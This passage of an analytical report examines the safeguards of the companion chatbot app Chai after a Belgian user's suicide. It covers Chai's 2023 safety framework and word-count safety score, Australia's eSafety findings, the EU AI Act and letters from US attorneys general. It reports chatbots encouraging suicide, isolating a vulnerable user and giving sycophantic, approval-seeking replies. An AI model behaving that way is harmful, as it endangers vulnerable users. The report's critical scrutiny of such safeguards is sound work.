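The live filter is the part of the paper most relevant to the suicide warning. The paper describes it loosely, but it apparently rejected unsafe replies before users saw them, thereby changing the reply itself. The experiment lasted 30 days and was published in April, so it must have begun by the end of March. Chai was therefore already testing a stronger kind of safeguard on some users at about the time it introduced the notice, and its own results suggested that the filter would not drive people away.

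### Chai's safety framework

In June the company described its wider approach in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), which set out three kinds of safeguard. Before a new character goes public, Chai runs thousands of past conversations through it and checks samples of its replies with a safety classifier. Chai discards the character if the classifier rates it too unsafe. The company also retrains its language model frequently on recent conversations and logs every exchange so that staff can review problems.

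Screening user-made characters is sensible, and it could catch one whose prompt makes it cruel or violent. Its ability to catch one that encourages suicide depends on whether the past conversations include suicidal users and the classifier recognises harmful answers to them. The paper doesn't cover either point or report how many characters Chai rejected.

Retraining is less clearly a safeguard. Its stated purpose is to keep the model up to date with what users write, and Chai also used users' ratings and suggested replies to update its reward model. In the April experiment, training on all of the users' edits lowered the safety score from 60.0% to 45.7%, so learning from users makes a chatbot safer only if someone first removes the harmful examples.

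If Chai was already keeping these logs when Pierre used the app, it had a complete record of his conversations, which outsiders lack. Lu and colleagues write that such records let developers find the cause of undesirable behaviour, but they do not report any review of his case.

To measure progress, they counted unsafe words. They compiled a list, V, of words related to hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence, and calculated what share of all N words in a day's conversations were on it:

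s = [1(w₁ ∈ V) + 1(w₂ ∈ V) + … + 1(w_N ∈ V)] / N

Each term is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The researchers call the result a safety score, although a lower number is supposed to mean a safer app.

This measure can rank a harmful reply as safer than a helpful one, as two invented replies to a suicidal user show. One character writes, "If you are thinking about suicide, please call a helpline tonight." If "suicide" is on the list, one of the eleven words counts as unsafe, for a score of about 9%. Another character writes, "You don't need a doctor. Nobody understands you the way I do." That reply discourages the user from getting help and isolates him further, but none of its twelve words is likely to be on the list, so it would score 0%.

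Even a harmful reply that did contain a listed word would barely change the score. Chai reported about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words a day. If a thousand users a day each received a dangerous reply containing one listed word, the score would rise by 0.0001 percentage points. The count also includes what users write, so the score would rise if more people told a character that they felt suicidal, however the character answered.

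A word count is easy to run, covers every conversation, and can reveal a large change in the amount of sexual or violent language. The researchers acknowledged that it was only a proxy for safety. They reported clear improvements after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and took these as grounds to believe that "our model is safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

The results do not support that conclusion. Two of the three improvements came months before De Standaard's reporters found a character that encouraged suicide and gave no warning. The March update may have included the suicide warning, but a notice about suicide would not reduce the number of listed words. Chai could have tested the danger more directly with its existing screening system. It could have run conversations with suicidal users through its characters and counted how often the replies encouraged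 suicide, but the framework paper contains no such count.

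## What regulators asked and found

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, met Pierre's family in March 2023 and called the case a serious precedent. Dewitte and De Ketelaere complained to the data protection authority, and an investigation followed. By early December 2026 it had no publicly known outcome, and there was no sign that any country had fined Chai. A decision under data protection law would mainly concern how Chai handled personal information, so it might not address the chatbot's part in the death.

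There is no known lawsuit against Chai either. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) surveys chatbot cases listed on US federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general up to 25 October 2026. The main defendants were Character.AI and OpenAI, and no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The survey does not cover Belgian courts, and a private settlement would not appear in public records.

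### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, but it has no section on companion chatbots. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Since August 2026 a company like Chai has also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

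Disclosure would have done little for Pierre, who told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot. The ban on manipulation is more relevant to his case but hard to apply, because a regulator would have to show that Chai's techniques had impaired a user's ability to make an informed decision. Training a chatbot to be engaging does not prove that by itself. The Act also contains no specific duty to recognise a suicidal user or show a helpline number.

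### Australia's notice to Chai

The most detailed official account of Chai's safeguards comes from Australia. On 16 October 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to Chai and three other companion apps: Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety warned that companies that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. It summarised the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025.

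The questions were about protecting children, and Pierre was an adult, but most of the safeguards they covered protect adults too, and the companies' figures are global. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion and 1% had used Chai. That 1% is only about 20 respondents, but it would correspond to roughly 25,000 children across the country.

eSafety did not test the apps or verify what the companies told it. Chai's answers therefore deserve different degrees of trust. A company has little reason to invent a missing safeguard, so its admissions are fairly strong evidence. Its assurances that a safeguard existed are weaker, and they leave open how well it worked.

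### Staff, complaints and children

Chai reported 6.5 staff responsible for trust and safety, which means preventing and handling abuse and harm. The figure combined moderators, some of them contractors, and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. eSafety called the numbers limited. Character.AI had 37 such staff, and Chub AI and Nomi had none. Chai's team is a large share of its small workforce, but it is small for an app with millions of users.

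Over the three months, Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm material, 504 about pornography and 8 about child sexual exploitation and abuse. It said it removed such content when reported and banned the account responsible. Character.AI confirmed 642 reports about self-harm, but ranking the two apps by these figures would require knowing how many people used each and how easy it was to complain.

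The figure of twenty-eight is also a poor guide to how often Chai's characters encouraged self-harm, because it depends on users reporting them. Someone attached to a character may not want to report it, and a user in Pierre's state might not see anything wrong.

Chai admitted that it took no action when it found users below its minimum age. The other three companies said they permanently banned or suspended such accounts. All four relied on app store ratings and on users stating their own age. Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search if a classifier flagged them as unsuitable for children, but this only made those characters harder to find.

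eSafety also noted that neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities or to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Companies based in the United States have a legal duty to report such material to the centre when they find it.

### Testing before release

In 2023 De Ketelaere complained that companies released chatbots without testing them for harm. Chai told eSafety that it now red-teamed each model before release and tested models already in use at regular intervals. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of their models.

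When testing exposed a failure, Chai retrained its safety classifiers. It also tracked how often users had conversations on prohibited topics, and used a "family friendly score" to measure and reduce pornographic replies. If the account is accurate, Chai had adopted a basic practice that was missing from its published safety work in 2023. But eSafety published no results from the tests, such as how many conversations about suicide the testers tried or how many went wrong. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous messages the tools missed.

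Chai was still training its models on users' conversations, as were Character.AI and Nomi. Chai said classifiers removed harmful material before training, a step its own 2023 experiment had shown to be necessary.

### What the percentages mean

eSafety criticised Chai for not checking the outputs of all its relevant models. The regulator gave the details as percentages of the company's models and withheld the total, but the total is easy to work out. Chai said that an outside partner hosted one of its models, and eSafety put that share at 11%. One is 11% of nine, and the other percentages also fit a total of nine models:

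| What was checked | Chai checked it | The partner checked it | Nobody checked it | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 3 models (33%) | 1 model (11%) | 2 models (22%) | 3 models (33%) |
| Models' outputs | 2 models (22%) | None | 1 model (11%) | 6 models (67%) |

The 67% represents six of the nine models, whose outputs eSafety would not expect a company to check, such as models that only turn text into speech and models that evaluate other content for safety. It is therefore not a gap in protection. Chai checked two of the three models that were in scope. The partner hosted the third, which accounts for the 11%.

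The gap affected one model, but only three models had outputs that needed checking. How much it mattered depends on how many conversations that model handled, which eSafety did not disclose. Chai defended the gap by saying that the partner screened users' messages, "resulting in harmful outputs being blocked at the infrastructure level". Screening messages would stop some harmful replies, but an innocent message can also get a dangerous answer, as Pierre's worries about his family did.

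The two models that received unchecked messages may have been speech models, which mostly read out text that another model has written. If so, the gap would be less serious, but the published figures do not show what kind of models they were.

Chai used a reward model to check the outputs it did check. It had used the same technique in 2023 to keep users talking. A reward model can instead favour safe replies if it is trained to give harmful ones low scores. eSafety did not publish how Chai trained the newer version, or what happened when every available reply scored badly.

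### Did Chai direct suicidal users to help?

eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chub AI and Nomi did not do so either, while Character.AI did. In March 2023 Chai had promised a helpline notice under any conversation about suicide. Either that notice had gone by the summer of 2025, or Chai left it out of its answers to a regulator that was asking about exactly this kind of measure. eSafety did not mention the notice.

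Chai's description of its system seems to conflict with the finding, and eSafety published both without reconciling them. Chai told eSafety that when a classifier flagged an intention to self-harm, a different model replied in place of the usual chatbot and offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". This would be a better safeguard than the 2023 notice, which left the character's reply unchanged.

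The timing probably explains much of the conflict. The finding covers July to September, but Chai wrote its answers after the notice of 16 October. In one of them it said it was "rolling out a user message refusal and redirection system" for self-harm and child abuse material. eSafety also listed the redirection of harmful messages among the changes Chai had made, or intended to make, since receiving the notice. The system may therefore have reached few users, or none, by the end of September.

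But the timing does not explain everything, because Chai described the second model in reply to a question about the mechanisms it had in place during those three months. In another answer, Chai said only that this model told users their message was inappropriate, and did not mention resources. Perhaps the model was already running by September but only refused to discuss the subject, and Chai added the offer of help later. A bare refusal could be worse for a suicidal user than the old notice, since it would not suggest anywhere else to go.

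eSafety could have cleared this up by sending the app a few test messages, as newspaper reporters did in 2023. Without such a test, the finding is the safer guide to the summer of 2025. Chai's description is better read as an account of what it was building.

### Sentiment or intent?

The regulator also asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which labels the emotional tone of text as positive, negative or neutral. It argued that this could catch a conversation slowly turning dark. None of the four companies used it. Chai said it deliberately avoided the method, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling", and classified the user's intent instead.

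Chai has a good point, because a tool that measured only tone might flag a story and miss a person in danger. If a user writes, "The knight wept over the body of his son," the sentence is bleak but probably part of a story. Another user might write, "I feel calm now. Soon we will be together for ever." The tone is positive, but after weeks of talk about death it could be a warning.

Classifying intent is better suited to this problem but doesn't remove it. People can express a real wish to die through role-play, in words that may look the same as those of someone inventing a scene. Pierre's offer to sacrifice himself for the planet could have passed for fiction. A classifier that assesses one message at a time would also have difficulty detecting the weeks-long decline that eSafety hoped to detect. Chai did not say how much of a conversation its classifier covered.

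### The end of free access in Australia

Chai told eSafety that as of 8 March 2026 it no longer provided free access in Australia. People could still download the app but needed a paid subscription to chat. New Australian codes on age-restricted material took effect the next day. According to eSafety, the codes require companion chatbots to either prevent sexually explicit content or check users' ages, and to provide crisis and mental health information. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million, roughly a third of Chai's reported annual revenue.

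Requiring payment will keep out some children, but it is not a real age check, because a child can use a parent's account or card. It also does not protect an adult like Pierre. Chai's other changes after the notice, redirecting harmful messages and upgrading its system for user reports, are more relevant to suicide.

On 9 March, the company announced a proper age check that would use Apple's and Google's age verification tools, introduced region by region (Chai, 2026). Where those tools were unavailable, it might ask for a subscription instead, according to TechIntelPro's *CHAI AI to Implement Native Age Verification Using Apple and Google APIs* (2026). The Australian paywall seems to have been an early use of this fallback.

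Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s there. A regulator's questions, followed by enforceable rules, changed what these companies offered within about five months. The 2023 Belgian complaints have had no comparable effect that is publicly known.

### Letters from US attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general wrote twice to a group of AI companies that included Chai. Forty-four of them signed the letter of 25 August 2025, which followed reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. They demanded policies with safeguards against sexualising children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," they wrote. Their national association, NAAG, acknowledged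 that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

The letter of 9 December is more relevant to Pierre's death because it also covered adults. In it, 42 Attorneys General (2025) objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". These are replies meant to win the user's approval and replies that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot presents itself as a living being. The Attorneys General warned that such replies might already break state laws on defective products and unfair business practices. La Libre had made a similar complaint about Eliza.

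The attorneys general made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. They wanted safety tests before release, outside audits, and a permanent warning on the screen where users type. They also wanted companies to tell users when they had been exposed to harmful replies, and to publish rules on when to report concerns about self-harm to mental health professionals, the police or parents.

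One demand was to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". This would be difficult for Chai, where the same engineers on a small team work on both. The attorneys general also criticised training that gives too much weight to users' short-term approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. Chai's 2023 method used a different signal but raises the same concern.

Being on the list of recipients is not evidence that Chai had broken the law. The attorneys general attributed none of their examples to Chai, and all the deaths they listed were American. They did not mention the Belgian case, although it was one of the earliest deaths publicly linked to a companion chatbot. They may have chosen cases from their own states, or not known about the Belgian one.

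Chai has made no known public reply to either letter. Replika responded to the August letter in a statement to 404 Media, saying it shared the commitment to protecting children (*Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*). Chai may have replied privately, since the December letter asked for answers by email and, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (2025), the attorneys general also requested meetings. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first chatbot harm case brought by a US state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

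### Chai in 2026

Chai has kept growing despite the scrutiny, according to its own figures. On its website, Chai reported more than 10 million users, 11 engineers and $40 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) for 2025. Chai (2026) reported that this revenue had passed $80 million by the end of March 2026 and put the company's estimated value at $2.4 billion. By July, the company reported annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

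Beauchamp is still the company's chief executive. The July press release from PR Newswire calls him the founder and does not mention Thomas Rialan, whose current role is unclear.

In that release, Chai announced that Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store. Apple reviews every update, so this could have been routine, but companies rarely issue a press release about it. Beauchamp said the whole team worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to finish a new safety system, which suggests unusual pressure. He said the system gave staff more tools for human oversight and called this version the safest the company had released. The release does not explain the urgency, and the outcome of the review is not publicly known.

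Earlier, in October 2023, new users could not find the app on either Apple's or Google's store, according to PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS*. The cause is unknown, so it would be wrong to treat the disappearance as a penalty for Pierre's death. But it showed how much power the two stores have over Chai, since they can cut off new users without waiting for a court or a regulator.
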